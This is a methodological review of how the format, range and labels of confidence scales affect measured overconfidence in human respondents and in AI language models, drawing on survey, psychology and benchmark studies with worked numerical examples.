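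Using words such as "likely" instead of numbers would remove the ambiguous 50. But people attach different probabilities to the same word, and researchers can't compare a word directly with how often something happens.

Practice questions with known answers can show whether respondents understand the scale. In the survey described in *Touching beliefs*, everyone gave 0% to an impossible event, and 95% gave a consistent answer for a certain one. Respondents had more trouble with intermediate probabilities. When the true chance of picking a particular kind of ball was 40%, the average answer was 34.5%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. About 9% of respondents gave inconsistent probabilities for going to the market within two days and within two weeks. Practice questions about only impossible and certain events would miss these difficulties.

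### Numbers below 50 after a choice

After choosing between two answers, a respondent can sensibly report confidence below 50%. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, used a 0–100% scale because people in their pilot studies sometimes felt they had just made a mistake and could not report this on a 50–100% scale. They told participants to use 0–49% only when they thought they had answered wrongly, with 0% meaning they were certain of the error.

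In the first experiment, ten students judged which of two lines was nearer to, or farther from, a central marker. Half of them had to respond within 450 milliseconds, and the other half were rewarded only for accuracy. After each confidence report, the computer told them whether they had been right. The students reported confidence below 50% on 1,483 trials, about 10% of the total. The hurried group did so on about 18% of its trials, compared with about 2% (153 trials) for the group rewarded only for accuracy.

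When people thought they had made an error, they usually had. But they were too sure of it, since answers they rated at 10% were right more than 10% of the time. In a second experiment with harder comparisons, 20 students gave ratings below 50% on about 7% of trials. Feedback after each trial helped them tell likely errors from less likely ones.

In Weber and Brewer's face-recognition experiment, by contrast, ratings below 50% did not separate near-certain errors from doubtful decisions. The difference may be due to the kind of mistake people made. Baranski and Petrusic suggest that some low ratings came from people who knew the right answer but pressed the wrong button, and others from people who reconsidered their judgement afterwards. People can notice at once that they pressed the wrong button, but someone who misremembers a face may have no new evidence that the memory is wrong.

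A third experiment fits this explanation. Ten students looked for a tiny gap in a square that appeared for 50 milliseconds, with no response deadline and no feedback. They gave ratings below 50% on only 8 of 3,200 trials, and five of those eight answers were wrong.

People answering general-knowledge questions at their own pace probably make few slips of this kind, so a low rating is more likely to be a second thought or a misreading of the scale. Researchers can check which by calculating how often answers rated below 50% were right. If clearly fewer than half were right, people were reporting real doubts about their choices. If about half were right, they may have been using low numbers for guesses. This check needs more than a handful of such reports, and the third experiment had only eight.

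The overconfidence score also depends on how detected errors are treated. Suppose people answer 100 two-option questions. They give 80% confidence to 90 answers, of which 72 are right. They think the other ten answers are wrong, and eight of them are.

| Treatment of the ten suspected mistakes | Mean confidence | Proportion right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents say 10% on a 0–100% scale | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
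| Respondents have to say 50% on a half-range scale | 0.77 | 0.74 | +0.03 |
| Researcher leaves the ten answers out | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The half-range scale raises the overconfidence score by four percentage points because it prevents people from reporting mistakes they have noticed. This may be one reason Ronis and Yates found more overconfidence on that scale than on a 0–100% scale used after a choice. Baranski and Petrusic left ratings below 50% out of their main analysis, so their overconfidence scores exclude answers that people had come to think were probably wrong.

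### Whether the middle of the scale attracts answers

People may also favour the middle of a range when they have little other information. In *Possible Role of the One-half Heuristic in Overconfidence Research*, Zíka and Tracy (2025) studied a tendency to estimate half of the maximum possible value. They had 120 people play rounds of Rock–Paper–Scissors and estimate their own scores and the average score. Each round was worth up to 40 points, and the average score was 16.6, 20 or 23.3, depending on the group.

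People appeared well calibrated when the average was 20. They appeared to overestimate their scores when it was lower and to overrate themselves relative to others when it was higher. Someone who always guesses 20 will be 3.4 points too high on average in the lowest-scoring group and 3.3 points too low in the highest, whatever they think of their own ability.

These participants estimated scores, not probabilities, so we can only infer how the result applies to confidence scales. If people also drift towards half of the maximum when they give probabilities, their answers will move towards 50% on both the half-range and the full-range scale. On a no-choice scale, this would lower folded confidence and could hide overconfidence. But if people drift towards the middle of the scale they see, their answers on the half-range scale would move towards 75%. Mean confidence in the half-range studies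 that Juslin and colleagues reviewed was 73%, close to that midpoint, but people who were about 73% sure on average would give the same result.

### Asking for a frequency instead of a probability

*Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* describes three experiments in which college students answered 40 two-option general-knowledge questions. Some gave the probability that their answer was correct. Others estimated how many they would get right "out of 100 questions for which you felt this certain".

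The frequency question tended to produce lower numbers, less scatter and fewer answers of complete certainty. This may be because it reduces random response error, which inflates confidence on hard half-range tests. It may also encourage people to draw on how often they have been right before, or to reach a number by a simpler method.

This question is still about one answer at a time. Asking people how many questions they got right on the whole test produces a single estimate, with no information about individual answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that such estimates would differ systematically from people's average confidence, so researchers should not substitute one for the other.

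### Model instructions

The wordings below apply these findings to each format. Researchers should test them in think-aloud interviews before using them, as Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff did with the youth survey, and should give the same explanation of probability to every group they compare.

For a two-option question with a half-range scale:

> Choose the answer you think is more likely to be correct, even if you are unsure. Then give the probability that your choice is correct, from 50% to 100%. Say 50% if both answers seem equally likely and 100% if you are certain. If you say 70% for many answers, about 70 in every 100 of them should be correct. If you change your mind, change your choice before you give a number.

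A 0–100% scale after a two-option choice is useful mainly when respondents cannot change their first answer, as in a test of quick reactions. If they can change it, they have no reason to report confidence below 50%.

> Choose an answer. You can't change it afterwards. Then give the probability that it is correct, from 0% to 100%. Say 50% if both answers seem equally likely. Use a number below 50% only if you now think you chose the wrong answer. For example, 20% means you think the other answer has an 80% chance of being correct. Don't use a low number just to say you are unsure.

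With more than two options, or with an open question, low numbers have a different meaning:

> Choose the answer you think is most likely to be correct, then give the probability that it is correct, from 0% to 100%. The probability can be below 50% even if no other answer seems more likely. If you are choosing between four answers and have no idea which is correct, say 25%. If another answer now seems more likely, switch to it before you give a probability.

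For a no-choice question:

> Give the probability that this statement is true, from 0% to 100%. Say 0% if you are certain it is false and 100% if you are certain it is true. A low number means you think it is probably false, not that you are unsure. Say 50% only if it seems equally likely to be true or false. If you know very little, give your best estimate. You can then tell us whether you knew the chances.

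The follow-up should come after every answer, not just after 50s: "Was that a good estimate, or did you not know the chances?"

For a question that asks about every option:

> Give each answer the probability that it is correct. Your numbers must add up to 100%. If you have no reason to prefer any answer, give them all the same number. You can change your numbers until you move on.

When respondents can change a choice, the researcher should keep both the original and the final answer, and calculate overconfidence from the final answer and its confidence rating. Pairing the original answer with the later rating would make people look overconfident whenever they had corrected a mistake. If a respondent who can't change their choice gives it 30%, the survey can display the question "Do you now think the other answer is more likely?" Respondents who reply "no" have misread the scale and should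 give a new number. If they reply "yes", the researcher should keep the 30%.

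## Setting the confidence scale for an AI model

To measure how sure an AI model is, researchers usually have it answer a question and then write a number from 0 to 100, called its verbalized confidence. They can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model gives to tokens, the words and word fragments it could write next. Verbalized confidence requires no access to a model's internal workings, so researchers can use it with any commercial model.

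The model chooses an answer, then rates its confidence on a full-range scale. As with people, its score may depend on the scale's range, labels and number of steps.

### The prompts in current benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, uses a typical prompt. The model has to give an explanation, an answer and "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". The prompt does not define 0%, 100% or anything in between. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark for web-search agents, uses the same confidence instruction, taken from the earlier benchmark BrowseComp. *Video-Browser* (2025), which tests how well agents find information in online videos, uses a scale from 0 to 1.

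A half-range scale would not suit the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. About three quarters of them are open-ended, so a random guess would almost never be right, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. In the benchmark's first results, from early 2025, the most accurate model got 13.4% right. A half-range scale would have kept its mean confidence at 50% or above, so its overconfidence score would have been at least +0.37 however unsure it was.

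Benchmarks also differ in how they score a missing confidence rating. *Humanity's Last Exam* counts it as 100%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and counted each refusal or unreadable response as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Counting those responses as 100% instead of 25% would raise its mean confidence by 14 percentage points.

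The choice of bins also affects what calibration error measures. *LoHoSearch* and *Video-Browser* calculate expected calibration error (ECE) with five equal bins, so the top bin runs from 80% to 100%. If all of a model's reports fall in that bin, the ECE is the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and it does not measure whether answers rated 99% were right more often than answers rated 80%.

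### Clustering on round numbers

This matters in practice because models tend to report confidence near the top of the scale. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the confidence levels models reported were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Small models can be more extreme. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

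In *Rescaling Confidence*, Dai (2026) measured this clustering in six larger models and tested whether a different scale would reduce it. The models answered 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge; 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K; and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. After each answer, they gave their confidence as a whole number. On the standard scale, 0 meant "no confidence at all" and 100 meant "absolute certainty". Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment.

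| Model | Most common report | Share of reports | Share of top three values | Proportion right at the most common report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% |

The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Every model was overconfident at the value it used most often, by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Qwen3-30B.

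Rounding does little harm in itself. If a model rounds 93% to 95%, its expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0004. Giving the same number to answers with very different chances of being right does more harm, because nobody can then tell which answers are more likely to be right.

Clustered reports can still rank answers usefully. *BrowseConf* (2025) describes web agents that were right at most 53% of the time when they reported 90–94% confidence. But their accuracy was close to zero when they reported less than 70%, and more than double the average when they reported above 95%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, used the full range of the scale and was more accurate when it reported higher confidence.

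Models may pick round numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. Dai looked for this preference in the token probabilities of LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B just before they wrote their confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92% to 94% of the probability. This shows a strong preference for round numbers, but not where it came from.

The models still favored multiples of five on scales with unusual ranges, though less strongly. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible values are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of reports. Depending on the model, 9% to 21% of reports on that scale were clearly outside the permitted range.

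### How meta-d′ and M-ratio work

Dai compared scales mainly using two measures from psychology, meta-d′ and M-ratio. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) explain why these measures are useful. Someone who is good at a task has better information about which answers are right, so their confidence will usually separate right from wrong answers better. A researcher studying confidence on its own has to allow for this effect of skill.

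The calculation starts with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative. It says "positive" for 84% of the positive reviews (its hit rate) and for 16% of the negative ones (its false-alarm rate). Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations.

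The next step is to calculate meta-d′ from the confidence reports. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available information when judging confidence, would need to produce the same pattern of confidence for right and wrong answers. If the model's reports match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its meta-d′ is 1.5. The M-ratio, which researchers call metacognitive efficiency, is meta-d′ divided by the model's actual d′ of 2, or 0.75. An M-ratio of 1 means that the model uses all the information behind its answers when it reports confidence, and 0 means that its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

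These measures assess discrimination, not calibration. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. Their confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but they are very overconfident about their mistakes. A scale that improves the M-ratio may therefore not reduce the overconfidence score.

Meta-d′ also assumes a task with two possible responses. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the M-ratio for open questions, but Cacioli later withdrew those results. Open questions have no two-way decision from which to calculate d′, so d′ and meta-d′ had both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1. Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure of how much the confidence reports reduce uncertainty about whether an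 answer is right. This measure works for any number of options.

Dai's ratios are not all close to 1, so they don't show that symptom. But MMLU has four options and GSM8K requires a numerical answer, so the usual definition of d′ does not apply to either. The ratios are more useful for comparing one model's reports on different scales than as literal shares of the available information.

### Coarser and finer scales

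Dai tried five scales that started at 0 and had between 6 and 101 possible values. The table gives the M-ratio for each, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
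| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model, and Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale stayed the same size when Dai made the output of two models more random. For GPT-5.2, the advantage also remained when one prompt told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster and another reversed the labels at the ends of the scale.

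Models spread their reports out more on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. On MMLU, the variety in GPT-5.2's reports rose from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about seven. This is surprising because a 0–20 scale has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100. Models could have converted their usual reports, turning 95 into 19, and nothing would have improved. Perhaps 19 out of 20 is a less automatic response than 95 out of 100.

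The advantage of the 0–20 scale is modest, though, and part of it may come from how M-ratio is calculated, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. LLaMA-4-Scout's M-ratio was 9% higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, but its meta-d′ was only 2% higher. Most of the gain therefore came from a lower d′, even though the model answered just as many questions correctly.

The improvement in calibration is weaker still. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale when Dai used ten bins of equal width. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, the figures were 0.051 and 0.048. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change in binning shrank the 0–20 scale's advantage from 0.033 to 0.003. Most of the apparent improvement thus depended on where the bin edges fell.

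It is also too early to conclude that a scale with few steps is bad for models. Servajean and Servajean used a five-point scale on tasks with two possible responses, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The three models they tested had M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90.

### Raising the lower end of the scale

In another part of the experiment, Dai kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom from 0 to 20, 40 or 60. The bottom number still meant "no confidence at all". Raising it to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the M-ratio for all six models. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43.

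Before calculating these figures, Dai converted the reports to a common range by linear rescaling. A report c on a scale from l to u becomes

(c − l) / (u − l)

so that the lowest possible report is always 0 and the highest is always 1. The calculation of meta-d′ also needs a line between high and low confidence, which Dai drew at 0.9 and, as an alternative, at 0.95. After rescaling, these fixed cut-offs correspond to different reports on each scale. The table shows them with GPT-5.2's results.

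| Scale | M-ratio, GPT-5.2 | Width of the middle 90% of its reports | "High" with a cut-off of 0.9 | "High" with a cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 12.4 points | Above 90 | Above 95 |
| 20–100 | 0.90 | 11.3 points | Above 92 | Above 96 |
| 40–100 | 0.81 | 6.5 points | Above 94 | Above 97 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 2.9 points | Above 96 | Above 98 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, a report of 95 counts as high confidence on the first three scales but as low confidence on the 60–100 scale, so the result can change even if a model writes the same numbers. Suppose a model reports 100 for 40 answers, of which 38 are right; 95 for another 40, of which 34 are right; and 80 for the last 20, of which 8 are right. On the 0–100 scale, 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have high confidence. On the 60–100 scale, only the reports of 100 count as high, so the figures drop to 47.5%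 and 10%. The distance between the two percentages, measured with z as before, falls by about a fifth, from 1.53 to 1.22, only because of the cut-off. With other numbers, it could fall less or even rise.

An ideal measure would not depend on where the confidence cut-offs fall, but Servajean and Servajean note that researchers have recently challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of a respondent's general level of confidence. When Dai made the smallest change, from a 0–100 scale to a 0–97 scale, every model's M-ratio fell by 0.02. Dai suggests that 100 is an especially strong anchor, but the cut-offs may also have affected the result. A report of 90, the most common from both LLaMA models, is above the 0.9 cut-off on the 0–97 scale but not on the 0–100 scale.

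The cut-offs are unlikely to explain the whole drop on the 60–100 scale, because the reports also changed. If GPT-5.2 had given the same numbers as before, the middle 90% of its reports would still have covered about 12 points, but they covered fewer than three. Dai found that models' reports bunched more tightly near the top instead of spreading out over the new range, and bunched reports carry less information wherever the cut-offs are set.

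AUROC would help to settle how much the cut-offs contributed, because it depends only on the order of the reports, which rescaling doesn't change. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Dai gives AUROC for the 0–100 scale, but for the scales with raised lower ends gives only meta-d′, the M-ratio, ECE and how much of the range each model used.

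### Why this was not a test of half-range against full-range scales

Dai's experiment doesn't show that models do badly on half-range scales. Its 60–100 scale looks similar to one, but the experiment had no 50–100 scale, and most of its questions had more than two possible answers. More fundamentally, 60 meant no confidence at all in Dai's prompts, whereas 50% on a half-range scale means that the chosen answer has an even chance of being right. The numbers in the experiment were therefore confidence ratings, not probabilities.

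This makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a model reports 90 for every answer on the 60–100 scale and gets 80% right.

| Reading of the report | Confidence | Proportion right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled from 60–100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Taken as a probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The same confidence reports show underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on how the numbers are read. The rescaled reading fits the labels in the prompt. But a model that has seen many percentages in training may well write 90 to mean a 90% chance, regardless of how 60 is labeled in the prompt, and nobody can tell from the number alone which meaning is intended.

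ECE has the same problem. GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 on the 0–100 scale to 0.16 on the 60–100 scale, but this was the error of the rescaled reports. The bunching of reports near the top suggests that they had become too high, but ECE alone can't confirm this.

Rescaling would distort a true half-range scale even more, because its numbers are already probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model that averages 75% confidence on two-option questions would average 50% after rescaling and look underconfident by 25 points. A guess at 50% would become 0%, which means the answer is certainly wrong.

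The other researchers who have varied the range did not test half-range scales either. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared a 0–100 scale with 0–1, five letters, and five phrases from "very low" to "very high". *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared 0–100 with 0–1 for models that judge other models' answers. So we don't know whether AI models, like people, show less overconfidence on a half-range scale than on a no-choice scale.

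An experiment comparing these formats would be easy to run on an AI model. The same model could answer the same two-option questions in every format without remembering its earlier answers, as long as each question starts a new conversation. The prompt for the half-range scale would define 50% as a guess, and the researcher would score every reported confidence as a probability, without rescaling.

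### What "no confidence" means on a four-option question

The label "no confidence at all" is misleading even on the ordinary 0–100 scale. A model guessing among four answers could reasonably follow the label and report 0, although a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It guesses on 40 and gets 10 of them right. It gives 95% confidence to its other 60 answers, of which 48 are right. The table compares the results when it reports 0 for its guesses and when it reports 25.

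| Measure | Guesses reported as 0 | Guesses reported as 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Proportion right | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Overconfidence score | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.185 |

The zeros hide the model's overconfidence in its other answers and worsen its ECE and Brier score. This probably mattered little in Dai's data, because the models rarely reported low numbers on the 0–100 scale. It matters more on hard tests, where a model should often be guessing.

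ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability that the answer is correct and defining three points on the scale. In their prompt, 100 meant complete certainty, 50 meant a coin flip, and 25 meant "you are guessing randomly among the 4 options". The models did use the 25. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave almost all its reports either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

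A labelled number can also become a default, much as 50 does for people who mean "I don't know". A quarter of the questions in *ConfidenceBench* had answers that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that models tended to say 25% on these questions even though they were right far more often than that. They were probably right so often because some options were more plausible than others. The models could apparently use this to choose an answer, but did not raise their confidence to match.

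We can't tell whether the labels improved calibration overall, because every model saw the same prompt. But good labels aren't enough, since five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

### The wording of the request and reports on several answers

Benchmarks such as *Humanity's Last Exam* ask for a "confidence score", which does not have to mean a probability. Yang and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving 17 prompts to 11 models on ten datasets. For small models, asking for the probability that the answer was correct, instead of a confidence score, helped most. Their simplest comparison also changed the range from 0–100 to 0–1, but they tested a 0–1 confidence score too, so the two changes can be separated.

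Large models did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording with a longer explanation and five worked examples. With it, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. The same combination made small models' confidence reports much less reliable. The models were from 2024, and the best prompt for a current model may be different. Still, the results are a reason not to compare two models' calibration when each had its own prompt. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the method of measuring confidence as a potentially significant source of inconsistent findings.

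Another option is to have the model consider more than one answer. According to *Hearsay or Fact?*, Xiong and colleagues reduced calibration error by having models list several guesses with a probability for each. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had models divide 100% among the candidate answers, as in the every-option format. This improved the Brier score and ECE on several datasets, especially for smaller models. However, on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult maths problems, the model Qwen3-4B did worse on both measures than when it gave a single confidence number.

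## Asking an AI model for confidence before, with or after its answer

An AI model's reported confidence depends on the scale, when the model reports it, and whose answer the model is rating. People who chose an answer were usually less overconfident than people who rated an answer the researcher had picked. The two cases are harder to tell apart with a model, because a researcher can show the model its own answer, hide it, or attribute it to someone else.

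| Human protocol | Version for a model |
|---|---|
| Choice, then confidence | The model answers, then gives the probability that its answer is correct |
| No choice | The model gives the probability that a supplied answer is correct |
| Every option | The model gives each option a probability |
| Prediction before answering | The model gives the probability that it will answer correctly, then answers |

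Researchers still use methods introduced in two early papers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True), in which a model judges whether its own proposed answer is true, and the probability of the token "True" is taken as its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) had models write, in one reply, a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

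P(True) is a no-choice question only if the model can't tell that the answer is its own. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, describes the answer as one "you previously provided", so it is a choice-then-confidence question even though the rating is a separate request.

Asking for confidence "with" an answer usually means asking for it afterwards. Language models write from left to right, so a probability can depend on the answer only if the answer comes first. But a model that reasons before replying may reach an answer in its reasoning, so it may already have an answer when it gives a probability at the start of its visible reply.

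### Whether seeing its own answer makes a model more confident

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then asked each question again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b", not from numbers it wrote.

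Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The comparison is clearest when the advice was blank, because the second prompt then contained no new evidence. In that case, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer rose by about 21 percentage points between the two prompts when the answer was visible, but hardly changed when it was hidden.

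Further experiments tested three explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | How often Gemma changed the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| It copies whatever answer it sees | Show a wrong answer to an easy question as its own | 74.5%, against 8.8% for its real answer |
| Text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training | Use invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt | 17.2% when visible, 33.2% when hidden |
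| Any visible answer has this effect | Say that the answer came from another model | 33.2% when visible, 31.3% when hidden |

The last result matters most, because the effect disappeared when Gemma was shown the same kind of answer attributed to another model. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them.

A person can have a good reason to become more confident after choosing, since the choice may reflect a hunch they can no longer explain. This is a weaker defence of Gemma's behaviour, because its first answer came from the same question and the same trained network that it used the second time. Seeing that answer therefore gave it very little new information.

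In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a similar effect in written confidence. They took four-option questions from MMLU and presented each option in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

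| How the model reported confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Written percentage | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

The effect on written percentages ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B. The six models' written confidence also rose by an average of 16.5 points on an open-ended version of MMLU, so the effect was not limited to multiple-choice questions.

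The experiment measured the effect of attributing an answer to the model, not the effect of the model choosing it, because three of the four options were wrong and the model would not have picked many of them itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which improved calibration. But this generally lowered confidence in both right and wrong answers, so it would help an overconfident model and could harm an underconfident one.

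A model may also favour an answer because it is the kind of answer it would give. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, put supplied answers where five open models would normally have written their own guesses, without saying who had written the answers. On questions a model had got wrong, it was 4.4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's, and about as confident in the correct answer as in its own wrong one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, models were 11.4 points more confident in a correct answer when it was given in its standard form than in an accepted alternative form. Comparisons between a model's own answers and supplied ones therefore need to control for wording.

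These findings don't contradict the human evidence that choosing first tends to lower overconfidence. The human studies compared confidence in chosen answers with folded ratings of stated answers, whereas the model studies compared ratings of an answer when it was visible or hidden, or when it came from the model or someone else. The model studies show that models favour answers presented as their own, but they don't show whether a model would be more or less overconfident if it made no choice.

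### Confidence before and after answering

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two probabilities. Before a model starts reasoning, its confidence should be the probability that it will get the question right. After it answers, its confidence should be the probability that this answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem on 60% of attempts. Half of its attempts look sound, and 90% of those are right. The other half contain a doubtful step, and 30% of those are right. Beforehand, the model should say 60% every time. Afterwards, it should say 90% or 30%. Mean confidence is 60% either way, so both overconfidence scores are zero, but the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.15. When both reports are calibrated, the improvement equals the variance of the later reports around the earlier one:

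0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09

Asking afterwards should therefore help most when the reasoning reveals something about the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence given before and after the answer, using 1,800 samples in each of several subjects. Confidence given afterwards was usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvements were generally modest and, as expected, largest in mathematics.

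However, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were significantly less overconfident when they gave their confidence first and answered in a separate request. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model asked beforehand can't become more confident from seeing its own answer, but it also can't use its reasoning to judge that answer. Which effect is larger could depend on the model and the subject. Neither result justifies always asking before or after.

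### Written numbers and token probabilities

Tian and colleagues found that written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for models trained on human feedback. Later researchers disagreed about which was better, and Kim and Kang show one reason why. They kept each answer, its written confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated its token probability. They used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities so that long answers didn't automatically score lower.

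| Confidence measure | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Written confidence | – | 0.70 |

These are averages over five models and four sets of questions. The token score separated right answers from wrong ones less well than written confidence did after the bare question, but better after the original prompt. The direction of miscalibration also changed. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, but above it in all 20 with the original prompt. A claim that a model's token probabilities are overconfident is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the prompt.

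Token probabilities can also have a hidden chance floor. If a researcher rescales the probabilities of "a" and "b" to total 100%, the more likely answer always gets at least 50%, as on a half-range scale. An open-ended answer has no such floor, and its token probability may be low just because there are many ways to phrase it.

Reasoning can also make token probabilities a poor measure of confidence, because a model that has just written that the answer is C will almost certainly write C again, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, met this problem when they compared token probabilities with written confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though written confidence often had slightly lower ones. Token probabilities tended to be higher than written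 confidence.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that an answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in written confidence, so written confidence is more than a report of those probabilities. Researchers can't substitute one measure for the other, but the finding doesn't show which is more accurate.

### Testing whether two probabilities add up to 100%

Folding assumes that a model which gives one of two answers 30% would give the other 70%. This is easy to test by asking about each answer in a separate conversation. If the model gives A the probability a and B the probability b, then

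δ = a + b − 1

should be zero. Suppose the model gives A 70% and B 48%. Confidence in A is 70% if the researcher asks about A, but only 52% if the researcher asks about B and folds the report. The difference is δ, or 18 points. If the model gives both answers more than 50%, even the implied choice depends on which answer the researcher names.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran this test on small models that acted as members of a simulated social network. In each request, they gave the model its own previous probability for a claim and its neighbours' probabilities. They then reversed the claim and all of these probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 classification questions with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model that returns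 probabilities instead of text.

| Model and type of report | Average total | Average distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, written, simulated network | 118% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-4B, written, real fact-checking claims | 119% | 33 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written | 105% | 12 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" as the first token | 74% | 29 points |
| Jev | 105% | 6 points |

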